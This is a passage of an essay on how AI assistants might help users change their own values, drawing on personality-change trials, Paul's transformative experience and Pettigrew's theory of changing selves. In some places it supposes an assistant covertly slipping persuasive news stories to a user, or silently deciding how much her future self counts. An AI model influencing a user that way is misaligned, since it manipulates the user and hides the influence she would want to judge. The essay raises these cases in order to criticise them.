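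Effort seems to me the wrong thing to care about. James would only have to swallow a pill, but he used his own judgement to choose the target, and he could keep checking his sentences against those of other judges. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* usefully quotes the view that a drug should have a "facilitating, rather than determining role" in moral learning. Bypassing is easiest to defend when it removes an obstacle to a value the person already holds on reflection, and harder when it creates the value, because the person has no chance to discover along the way that the value is bad.

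Even the first kind can go wrong if the reflective judgement is wrong. Douglas acknowledges this with the example of Heinrich Himmler, who thought morality required him to suppress sympathy for Jews. Huck Finn would also have taken a drug to suppress his sympathy for Jim. Someone who has to argue themselves out of a feeling, or practise not having it, has many chances to reconsider because they still have the feeling, and a pill would remove those chances.

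Chat assistants can't administer drugs, but they can do something close to what the man did with his television. Suppose a user asks the assistant that compiles her morning news to make her more generous. It could slip in a story about poverty each day without telling her which story it chose or why. She agreed to the general plan, but she can't judge a story as an attempt to influence her if she doesn't know it is one. Labelling the stories takes little effort and lets her object. If she says the labels spoil the effect, the assistant could drop them for an agreed month and then show her the full list.

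### Trials of deliberate change

All of this assumes that people can change themselves on purpose. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that an average of 60% of young adults across many countries want to change their personality. Psychologists usually measure personality with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability, whose opposite is negative emotionality.

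Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley ran two 16-week experiments with 135 and 151 students (*Volitional personality trait change*, 2015). In both, students who wanted more of a trait tended to report gaining it. Half of each group also got extra help, and the other half served as controls. In the first experiment, the students given extra help listed three ways to reach their goal each week, but this didn't help. Jarrett (2015), in *You can change your personality at will*, blames vague entries such as "be more sociable". In the second experiment, they wrote specific steps and plans of the form "if I'm in situation X, then I will do Y", and they changed more than the controls. The changes were small and self-reported.

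Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, then asked whether wanting to change is enough. Over 15 weeks, 377 students chose traits to work on and accepted weekly challenges, such as introducing themselves to someone new. There was no control group. Students who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Accepting challenges did not by itself predict change. Among students who completed the same number, those who had accepted more tended to move away from the trait they wanted. Perhaps failing at a plan is discouraging, or perhaps the students who took on too much were different to begin with. Either way, an assistant that writes the lawyer a ten-point plan and never follows up may not be helping her.

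The largest trial here tested an app called PEACH, whose chatbot predates today's language models. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, enrolled 1,523 people for three months of coaching. People who had the coaching changed more than a control group who waited a month to start. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to decrease one reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also reported increases (0.35), but the decreases they reported (0.22) weren't statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

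These numbers are encouraging, but the control group waited only a month, so there is no untreated comparison for the rest of the trial. Many people also dropped out, and those who persist with a coaching app for three months are probably the ones it suits. When Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, they could use only the 552 people who had completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. The clearest gains were in sociability, with more moderate ones in productiveness and organisation. The changes observers reported were small and not significant.

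Recent trials of language models have measured narrower things. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 21.6% of people who received personalised feedback from an AI coach reliably improved at communicating empathy, compared with 9.0% of those who had video instruction and 2.9% of a control group. Communicating empathy is a skill, and people can get better at it without feeling any more empathy. *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise coach with and without a language model and found no large short-term difference in physical activity, though it suggests that changes in people's mindset might affect their behaviour later. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), 300 people worked on a goal using one of five versions of a web application, four of them with a language model. The researchers measured every outcome at the end of the session, so the experiment can't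 show whether any change lasted.

A changed trait is not necessarily a changed value. Traits are usual ways of thinking, feeling and behaving, so the trait studies are evidence about character. Three months' coaching could make the lawyer more conscientious and help them make partner sooner. The figures in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* indicate that about 77% of the people in the PEACH trial wanted less negative emotionality, more conscientiousness or more extraversion. These changes are useful whatever someone cares about. Hudson and colleagues suggest that students who are unhappy at college want to be more conscientious because it might help with their work, which is self-cultivation in Callard's terms.

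Of the five traits, agreeableness is closest to what the trader asked for, because it includes compassion. Hudson and colleagues found no reliable link between completing agreeableness challenges and becoming more agreeable, although only 70 students had chosen to work on that trait. Practice may still change what someone cares about, as Pascal and Callard both expect, but these trials are weak evidence that it does.

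They do suggest how an assistant could help the lawyer. It could propose a plan such as "if a partner emails after eight, I'll answer in the morning", ask on Friday whether she kept to it, and make the next week's plan easier if she didn't. If the trials are any guide, change will come slowly. That will frustrate her, but it also gives her months to notice what is happening to her and stop.

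## Transformative experience and the limits of informed consent

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient agrees to a treatment after understanding what it is likely to do. The lawyer can come close to giving informed consent. She has had holidays when her family mattered more to her than the firm, so she has some idea of the life she is asking for. The young man drawn to the religious order has spent three weekends at the house but has never lived under a vow. If he can't find out what that life is like without living it, and living it would change what he cares about, it is hard to say what he would be agreeing to.

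### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which opens with an offer to become a vampire. Paul retells the story in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019). Dracula gives you a few moments to choose, and he won't ask again. You have long prepared for this by talking to vampires, who all recommend it. One of them, a friend, says that drinking blood used to disgust him and that he is sure you'll be very happy, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Despite all this testimony, you still don't know what being a vampire is like. The vampires may also approve of it only because Dracula's bite changed what they want.

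Paul thinks real people face choices like this, and her main example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, starts from the usual advice to couples, which is to imagine life with a child, imagine life without one and pick whichever seems better. This is a rough way of choosing by expected value, the method the student used when deciding whether to apply to university. Her argument against it runs roughly as follows:

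1. To choose rationally by expected value, you need at least an approximate value for each outcome that matters.
2. When people choose this way about children, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for them to live it.
3. Nobody can know what a radically new kind of experience is like before having it.
4. Having a first child is such an experience, so you can't give it even an approximate value.
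5. You therefore can't rationally choose to have a child, or rationally choose not to, on the basis of what you think it would be like.

Paul supports the claim about new experiences with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches you how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of your own.

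Special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. Under the cautious "maximin" rule, for example, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, can list "it tastes disgusting" as the worst outcome but can't say how bad that would be.

Paul's argument applies only to choices based on what someone imagines parenthood will be like. People can still have children for other reasons, such as wanting an heir. The argument also counts equally against both options, since someone who stays childless because they imagine misery is guessing as much as someone who becomes a parent because they imagine bliss. An assistant therefore can't use it to talk the young man out of joining the order, because he knows just as little about what he would miss by staying out.

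### How much people can know in advance

Many philosophers doubt that would-be parents know as little as Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their objections. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who brought up a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks imagination is a matter of degree, so a person could start from an evening's babysitting and work up to imagining parenthood. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a statistician's blog post, adds that couples often decide whether to have a second or third child, when they already know what having a child is like.

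Paul can accept much of this. She replies to Harman that a woman who already knows what parenthood is like won't find it transformative. So whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. If the young man spent four years in the army, he may already know much of what obedience is like. The assistant should ask what he has already experienced that resembles life in the house.

Nomy Arpaly thinks people fail to foresee what an experience will be like because they don't imagine the relevant details. For example, few people who picture a giraffe drinking coffee realise that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. An assistant can help people notice such details. The young man has probably pictured the silence, but perhaps not eating every meal for forty years beside a man who irritates him, or asking permission to visit his sick mother.

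### Two kinds of transformation

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned that without it. She calls it personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. She uses "transformative experience" only for an experience that does both.

Either kind of change can happen alone. A first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative but rarely alters anyone's priorities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example of the reverse in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. He imagines someone who expects to drift from liberal to illiberal views on immigration over twenty years. They may learn nothing new about what either view is like, yet they end up wanting different policies.

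Epistemic and personal transformations complicate a decision in different ways. With an epistemic transformation, you can't know beforehand how much you would value the outcome. With a personal transformation, you might know this but not how much weight to give it, because the valuation would be your later self's. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, observes that people who have had frontal lobotomies seem content afterwards, and that this is no reason to have one. Similarly, the trader would probably be at peace after losing his sympathy, but that is no reason to give it up. This leaves open whether the earlier or the later self should decide. The best-known reply to Paul first addresses the problem of not knowing the outcome's value.

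### Putting a probability on one's own future values

Pettigrew accepts that the young man doesn't know how much he would value monastic life. But people often have to choose without knowing something that matters, and the standard remedy is to assign probabilities. Pettigrew assigns them to the possible values of the person's own utilities, the numbers that represent how much they value each outcome. He calls this the fine-graining response because it divides one outcome into several. The young man can't say what "I join" is worth, but he can say what "I join and turn out to rate the life at 10" is worth, since the rating is part of the description.

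Suppose he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he would rate the new life at 10 and a 0.3 chance that he would rate it at −5. The expected value of joining is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. He rates staying as he is at 4, so he should join.

Pettigrew takes the probabilities mainly from the testimony of people who have already made the choice. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) defends a similar use of testimony. In its best-known example, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so you can rationally decide to look without knowing what you'll see. *Expecting the Unexpected* also contends that Paul's challenge to decision theory succeeds only where it relies on familiar problems, and that the novelty of the experience adds no further problem.

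The result depends on who gives the testimony. With the young man's ratings, joining beats staying only if the chance of the good outcome is above 0.6. Suppose he gets his estimate of 0.7 by asking current monks, seven in ten of whom rate their life at 10. If 30 of every 100 entrants have left and would have rated it at −5, only 49 of the 100 rate it at 10. The expected value of joining falls to 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × (−5) = 2.35, and he should stay where he is.

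Even accurate figures for all entrants may not apply to the young man, because he finds obedience repellent and most men who enter may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Moss's example of childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half.

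The scale is also a problem. Strohmaier and Messerli explain Yoaav Isaacs's objection that ordinary utilities have no common unit across people. One monk's 10 might be another's 6, so averaging their answers may mean nothing. A rating of 10 from the young man's future self is easier to compare with his rating of 4 now, but he can't ask that self. The calculation is best used to find out which assumptions his decision depends on, and an assistant that presents 5.5 as a finding would mislead him.

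### Whether relying on statistics is inauthentic

Paul replies that a choice based on other people's reports may be rational but isn't authentic. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because she reads that childless people tend to be better off. She also imagines Anne, who lives in a world where parents tend to be better off. Anne has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, but she has a child because of the statistics. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because neither woman takes her own feelings into account.

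According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, Paul holds that to choose authentically you have to imagine each outcome from the inside and value it yourself. She allows an exception when scientific evidence shows very accurately how an experience will turn out, so you can authentically refuse heroin without knowing what it is like. Nobody has evidence that good about parenthood or life in a monastery.

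Sally's decision is odd, but perhaps only because she uses the statistics badly. Her lifelong wish for a child is evidence about how she would respond to having one. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Pettigrew's method works best with reports from people who resembled the chooser before the experience, including in what they wanted. Sally would then look at how parenthood went for people who had longed for it, so her own feelings would matter a good deal.

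Paul's own solution is for people to decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, regardless of how it turns out. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that you can want to discover something without being able to imagine it, so this choice fails her own test for authenticity. The wish to discover also doesn't help someone choose between two unknown lives. The young man may have to decide between the order and marriage, and he would discover something from either.

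In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson challenge the assumption that what an experience is like matters so much. They call someone a "texture fetishist" if the value of an outcome, for that person, depends very largely on how it feels to live it. As Villiger presents their argument, everyone else can often choose rationally on other grounds. The argument fits the young man well. If he wants to join because he believes God is calling him, he might not withdraw on learning that the life is dull.

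Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli quantify a similar idea. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, someone deciding whether to have a child gives a weight of 0.4 to whether their partner wants one, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood is like. The partner wants a child, and money favours neither option. On these two factors alone, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. If the unknown experience of parenthood turned out to count entirely against having a child, not having one would still score only 0.425.

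Paul would object to the weight of 0.25. She argues that the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else, and the model rules this out by capping its influence at a quarter. Reuter and Messerli did find that people with and without children gave broadly similar weights, which is some evidence that becoming a parent doesn't radically change them. Vladimir Chituc and colleagues reply that people may give the experience a low weight because it is hard to evaluate, even though they care about it. The young man could likewise find the life so unbearable that he loses his sense of a calling.

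Paul's later account of authenticity is easier to accept. In *Reply to Symposiasts* she says choosing authentically means understanding that you are deciding what kind of person to become, and that expert advice about happiness can't settle this for you. The young man can meet that standard and still read every statistic he can find. An assistant would fail him if it only reported that most men like him end up happy.

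### How well people predict their own change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but expected to change relatively little. In a smaller experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

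Critics have questioned both halves of the comparison. First, people looking back may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked their personality results against a survey that had tested one group of people twice, about ten years apart. Recalled change was close to measured change, but the check didn't cover values. Second, people who expect to change but can't tell in which direction may sensibly predict that their score will stay the same. If the young man is as likely to become less devout as more devout, "about the same" is his best single guess, although it is almost certain to be wrong.

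That objection suggests that an assistant should ask him how likely he is to be much more devout in ten years, or much less, rather than how devout he will be. He can then express his uncertainty as probabilities, which Pettigrew's method requires, instead of making a single guess.

Research on predicting feelings is more extensive, and its results are mixed. Villiger cites Havi Carel and colleagues, who note that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine it would be. Healthy people may be predicting badly, or illness may change the standards by which people judge their lives. A meta-analysis by Marvin Mathony and Michael Messerli found that people predict their happiness after transformative experiences no worse than after familiar ones. This counts against Paul's claim that new experiences are a special case. But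 it doesn't show that people predict their happiness well in either case, and someone could foresee being happy without foreseeing what they would come to value.

The young man also differs from most people in these studies, who were predicting changes they hadn't asked for. He expects to change and wants to. He could still be wrong about the direction of the change, or about how much of it would be what he had in mind.

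### What the young man can agree to

An assistant can considerably reduce his ignorance. It can find accounts by men who stayed and men who left, especially any who began with his dislike of obedience. It can also look for what proportion of entrants leave and when, and tell him if no reliable figure exists. Even rough figures about regret are useful. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an estimate that about a fifth of parents regret parenthood, which is high enough to take seriously, though most people needn't expect it.

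The assistant has never lived in a monastery, so it can't offer its own testimony to a man considering joining one. But language models can describe the peace of monastic life very well, and a moving description might persuade him that he knows what it is like. The assistant should therefore say whose experience it is drawing on. Even then, neither it nor the monks can tell him what the life will be like for him.

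Small trials give him some of that knowledge directly. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on "big decisions" came before Paul's, thought people could approach them reasonably by making them less abrupt and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Catholic orders already require at least a year as a novice and at least three more under temporary vows before final vows. But a month at the house while he still has his flat can't show him what it is like to have nowhere else to go. Each stage may also change how he judges the next. He could freely agree to every step and still end up somewhere he would have refused to go at the start, so he should compare each new step with his original reasons as well as with the last step.

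He also needs to know what he can't undo. Paul notes that a choice can look reversible when its effects aren't. The young man could leave at forty, but he wouldn't get back the savings he gave away, and he might find it harder to start a career or have children. The assistant can discuss these losses with him and suggest postponing any that can wait. For example, he could rent out his flat for a year before selling it.

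Medical ethicists are having a similar argument about psychedelic therapy, which can change patients' values and is hard for them to imagine beforehand. Villiger reports that some writers doubt whether anyone can give informed consent to it. William Smith and Dominic Sisti think patients can if doctors use a more demanding consent process, and they point out that nobody questions consent to psychotherapy, which also changes people. One could reply that psychotherapy works slowly, while a psychedelic session can change someone in an afternoon. On that view, the young man's consent is stronger if he joins in stages, because he can withdraw it as he learns more.

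Although the young man can't know what the life will be like, he can still consent to it if he understands the risk he is taking, including the chance that he will come to approve of the life because it has changed him. A stricter standard would mean that hardly anyone had validly agreed to emigrate or have a first child. Farbod Akhlaghi goes further and argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. Asking the young man questions and giving him facts needn't breach that duty, but it might be a breach to withhold help until he could prove that he would be happy.

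An assistant could tell him: "I can show you what men who joined have said, including the ones who left. None of us can tell you how it will be for you, and if you end up content, that may be partly because the life has changed what you want. Which of these steps could you still undo in a year?" If he understands this and still wants to go, the assistant should help him arrange the month and ask him again before he gives away his savings.

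## Whose values count when a person's values change

The young man finds obedience repellent now but might come to treasure it. Even if he knew exactly what monastic life is like, he would still have to decide which of those judgements to act on. The lawyer faces the same problem with less guesswork. Suppose that, given her present ambitions, she rates staying as she is and making partner at 8 out of 10, and changing, with lower pay and free evenings, at 4. If she changes, she will rate her new life at 9 and the one she turned down at 1, so she would approve of a change she now opposes.

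Richard Pettigrew, whose method for putting probabilities on future values came up in the young man's case, struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), his book about such choices, he considers several ways of picking one set of values to decide by, and thinks none of them works in every case.

### Deciding by a single set of values

The lawyer could use the values she has when she decides. The usual theory of rational choice seems to imply that she should, and a defender can add that if she cares what her later self will think, her present values already include that concern. Pettigrew replies that deciding how much say a later self should have is different from wanting status. He also compares her to someone choosing for a group. If you listen to everyone else's beliefs and then rely on your own, nobody can call it unfair, because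 you all want true beliefs, but the others can object if you rely only on your own values and ignore theirs.

Using only her later values is no better, because it implies that she should adopt any values that her life would satisfy more fully than it does her current ones. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to give it up for that reason.

On another view, her values would not really change. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once asked why he would want to like it, since he would then eat it. But he wants food he enjoys either way, and learning to like broccoli would only change which food that is. Perhaps the lawyer, similarly, has only ever wanted a life she approves of. On this view, we should score each moment of a life by how far the person has what she wants at that moment, then add up the scores. Pettigrew accepts this for broccoli, but he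 describes a woman called Chinara who badly wants to have written a novel and expects to stop caring once she has finished it. She would never have a finished novel while she still wanted one, yet it would be perfectly reasonable for her to write it.

Second-order desires might settle the matter instead. Pettigrew agrees that they do for Giang, who values only seriousness, wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and could come to do so by spending time with a friend. But second-order desires often change along with first-order ones, and then the lawyer would also have to choose between two sets of second-order desires. She could also resolve a conflict between the two levels by dropping the second-order desire. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the subject deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it. That complaint is fair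 here, since people who ask for help changing a value are usually in Giang's position.

Finally, some lives might be objectively better than others, and when people's values change, they might be changing their opinions about which lives are better. If so, the lawyer should act on her best current estimate and treat her later opinion as evidence. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively worse than others, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But he finds it implausible that there is a fact about exactly how much better a life among books is than a life in nature. Someone who disagrees with him would still have to estimate these facts, and an assistant that supplied the estimate would in effect be choosing the lawyer's values for her.

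### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes the decision, rather like a chief executive who will later hand the company to a successor. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. It gives each option a a value V(a), and she should choose the option with the highest value:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a, s)

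Here s is one way her life could go, including how her values would develop, and P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a. Uₛᵢ(a, s) is how much her self at time i in that life values living it after choosing a. The weight αₛᵢ is how much that self counts, and the weights within each life add up to 1.

Suppose the lawyer is sure how each option would turn out. Leaving her past selves aside for now, we can give her present self a weight of w and her later self 1 − w. If she stays, her values stay the same, so both selves rate that life at 8 and its value is 8 whatever w is. If she changes, the value is 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, which is more than 8 only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight (w < 1/5).

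One could also let both selves judge both options. Her changed self would rate staying at 1, so staying is worth 8w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 7w, while changing is still worth 9 − 5w. Changing then scores higher whenever w is below 2/3. With equal weights, staying scores higher on the first reading, by 8 to 6.5, and changing scores higher on the second, by 6.5 to 4.5.

Pettigrew's formula follows the first reading, so each self rates only the life it is part of. In his main example, Aneri can work in conservation or join the police, and she now rates conservation at 5 and police work at 3. As a police officer she would come to value conformity more, and would rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. Pettigrew leaves that 1 out of his calculation. Setting aside her past selves, he concludes that she should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7. Leaving out the 1 seems right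 to me, because if Aneri works in conservation, or the lawyer stays, the self who would rate that life at 1 will never exist.

The averaging works only if all the selves use the same scale, which was already a problem with the monks' ratings. Pettigrew thinks one person's selves can be put on the same scale, though he doubts that people can do this by imagining themselves as a very different later self.

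The result can also depend on how fully the options are described. In one of his examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 if the description includes only that he becomes her parent. If it also specifies whether she turns out introverted or extroverted, adopting scores 0, because what he wanted in a daughter would shift as he got to know her. He recommends describing each outcome in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves would care about. "More time with the family" may be too vague for the lawyer if her later self would care a great deal whether her teenage children wanted her there.

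### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often recommend a change by saying "you'll be glad you did it," which sounds like sensible advice to someone who can't decide whether to go for a run. Pettigrew compares it with the case of Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, her child will be at no risk. She knows that if she conceives now she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have meant a different child, but that is a terrible reason not to wait.

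Elizabeth Harman, who discussed cases like this in 2009, objects that Deborah's later gladness could be entirely reasonable and still be no reason to conceive now, because it would come from love for a particular child who doesn't yet exist. Pettigrew adds that the reasoning ignores what Deborah wants now. He also thinks it relies on the wrong comparison, between the life her later self has and one she doesn't, when the useful comparison is between how she would rate each life while living it. Deborah would be equally happy with either child, so her present preference for a healthy one determines what she should do.

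The lawyer would be glad of either choice, by 9 to 1 if she changed and by 8 to 4 if she stayed. An assistant that told her only that she would be glad she changed would be arguing for the change while seeming to make a prediction.

Krister Bykvist's paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers the opposite case, in which a woman knows that she will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. She will have regrets either way, so she can't choose by trying to avoid regret. Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life you never lead has no bearing on what is prudent. Suppose that as a wife she would rate marriage 6 and single life 8, and as a single woman she would rate single life 3 and marriage 7. If she has no preference now, she should marry, because she would rate the life she is leading 6 if married and 3 if single, even though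 she will wish she hadn't married.

### Selves that are easy to please

Counting later satisfaction causes trouble because people who want very little are easy to satisfy, so almost any request to become like that would pass. Suppose the lawyer asks for help to want nothing beyond a warm room and a cup of tea. Her present self rates that life at 0, but she would rate it at 10 once she had it, and very little could spoil it. If her present self has a tenth of the weight, the change scores 9 and staying scores 8. If she has forty years left and each counts equally, her present self has a weight of 1/40 and the change scores 9.75.

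Pettigrew raises a similar worry, which he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman's past and present selves rate life in an oppressive society at 2, and all her selves would rate life in a reformed society at 4. If she could train herself to approve of the oppression, her future self would rate life under it at 9. The average rating would then be (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, compared with 4 for reform. Giving her selves equal weight therefore implies that she should learn to approve of the oppression instead of reducing it, which Pettigrew finds monstrous.

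In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easily they could satisfy them would have no real commitment to any cause, relationship or set of values. Being committed to art, for example, involves wanting to go on appreciating it. Voorhoeve therefore distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while the person's preferences stay fixed, from extended preferences, which compare combinations of a situation and the preferences the person would have in it.

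The lawyer's 4 may be her rating of how good the quieter life would be for someone as ambitious as she is now. Her extended preferences are about how good it would be if she had the values she's asking for, and she might rate that 8.5. Her present and later selves would then both rate changing above 8, so the weights wouldn't matter. If someone offered her the life with the cup of tea, she would probably still rate it 0.

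Extended preferences can also change, and then the conflict returns. Voorhoeve describes a struggling artist who rates his present life at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his life at 1. If we judge his life at each time by the values he has then, the change counts as an improvement, but this ignores his present interest in remaining someone who loves art. If we always judge by his present values, then years later we would be measuring a contented banker's life by standards he has abandoned. Averaging over time has both faults. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, averaging could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good, although he now sees no point in them.

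Voorhoeve wants a public measure of how well people's lives are going, for use in questions of justice, and suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise: health, leisure, friends and family, success in one's main projects, and the conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want. A life with a warm room and a cup of tea does badly on most of these. The list doesn't settle whether the lawyer should change, because both of her possible lives do well on it, but an assistant could use it to notice when a request would leave someone content with very little.

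### Setting the weights

To deal with easily pleased selves, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are more strongly connected to the present self, through shared memories and beliefs or through similar values. The self who wants only tea would get little weight because she shares few of the lawyer's values, while the self who puts her family first would get more because she still loves the same people. A later self can't overrule the lawyer just by holding its values more intensely, because its weight falls as its values move further from hers.

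A person's past values can count too. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees in cases where your past self made sacrifices that benefit you now. His example is Blandine, who gave up evenings with her friends to practise music and study, and who now cares only about physics. When friends invite her to join a band, he thinks she owes it to her earlier self to give that love of music some weight. But an action counts as a sacrifice only if the person wasn't seeking something in return. If the lawyer gave up her twenties to make partner, she was making an investment, and she owes her younger self nothing for that. If she did it to have choices later, she may owe her younger self something, but changing course is one of the choices she was working to have.

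Rationality does not require anyone to follow these suggestions. It requires only that the weights add up to 1, so the lawyer could justify either choice by picking suitable weights. Pettigrew admits in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary for a general audience published by Open for Debate, that a person's duties to their other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". Burri argues in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) that this limits how much the theory can help anyone decide.

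Burri also doubts that closeness is the right guide. Pettigrew's Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows he will be more selfish when he retires. Closeness favours his generous present self, which seems right. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now and expects to become generous. Judged by closeness, she should keep the money, but her later values may deserve more weight because they are arguably better. The same reasoning counts against the trader's later self, who would be calmer because he had stopped caring about hungry people. Pettigrew is open to giving no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible, but someone then has to judge which values those are, and the formula provides no way to do that. It also includes only the trader's own selves and leaves out the people who go hungry.

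### Autonomy when selves change

Many accounts of autonomy say that people govern themselves when they would endorse their own preferences on reflection. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks when they have to endorse them. If endorsing a preference while you have it is enough, an addict may count as autonomous. If you have to endorse it beforehand, many parents don't count as autonomous, because they didn't endorse a parent's values before they had children. It is also unclear whether we should respect the autonomy of each self or of the whole person. The two can conflict, for instance when someone restricts what their later self can do.

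Approval afterwards is also a poor test. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, say that a nudge respects autonomy if the person is happy about it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that, when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The nudge passes the test but doesn't seem to have respected his autonomy, and Pettigrew doesn't offer a better test.

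The lawyer asked the assistant for the change before it happened, whereas the government had no such request. But she asked for one particular change. If the assistant's help also made her lose interest in the law altogether, the fact that she was now happy gardening wouldn't justify it.

An assistant won't know the right weights, but it can often find out whether they matter. Suppose the lawyer now rates staying at s and changing at p, and would rate changing at q once she had changed. If p and q are both above s, changing is better whatever the weights, and if both are below s, staying is better. The answer depends on how much each self counts only when one is above s and the other is below it. In her original case, s is 8, p is 4 and q is 9, so changing is better when her present self's weight is below (q − s)/(q − p) = 1/5. The assistant should first check that her rating of 4 takes into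 account the values she is asking for, since a revised rating may remove the conflict.

If the conflict remains, the assistant could tell her, "On these rough numbers, changing makes sense only if the person you'd become counts more than four times as much as you do now. Does that seem right to you?" She may decide that it does, perhaps because she will live with the result for thirty years.

The assistant can't stay neutral by declining to weigh a person's present self against her future self. If it judges only by what she values today, it gives her present self all the weight. If it judges by how satisfied it predicts she will be, it gives her present self almost none. Either way, the assistant has decided for her how much each self counts, and she may never learn that it did.

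## Requests to be held to a new value later

The lawyer could try to decide in advance how much her later self's wishes should count. She might ask the assistant to help her care less about status and add, "If I come back in two years wanting to make partner after all, don't help me." This is a natural request, since people who want to change often expect to slip back. But it is harder to grant than the rest of what she asks, because the assistant might one day have to refuse the person it works for.

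### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks them to let him go. He does ask, and they add more rope. When the ship is out of earshot, they untie him.

Asking to be held to a new value later can be a form of precommitment, which means acting now to restrict one's future choices. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster described precommitment as carrying out one decision in order to make a later one more likely, and required the first decision to start a process in the outside world. Giving your bank card to a friend would count, as would telling an assistant to refuse you if it really will, but a silent resolution to eat better would not. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) lists several methods,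 including removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and delaying it.

One reason to precommit is temporary weakness. Elster draws on the psychologist George Ainslie, who argued that people discount delayed rewards in a way that makes them reverse their choices. In a simple version of this discounting, a reward of size A that is D days away feels worth A/(1 + D). Suppose a burger on Saturday is worth 10, and the benefit of skipping it is worth 20 but arrives four days later. On the Monday before, the burger feels worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and skipping it feels worth 20/10 = 2, so skipping wins. On Saturday, though neither reward has changed in size, the burger feels worth 10 and skipping it only 20/5 = 4, so the burger wins.

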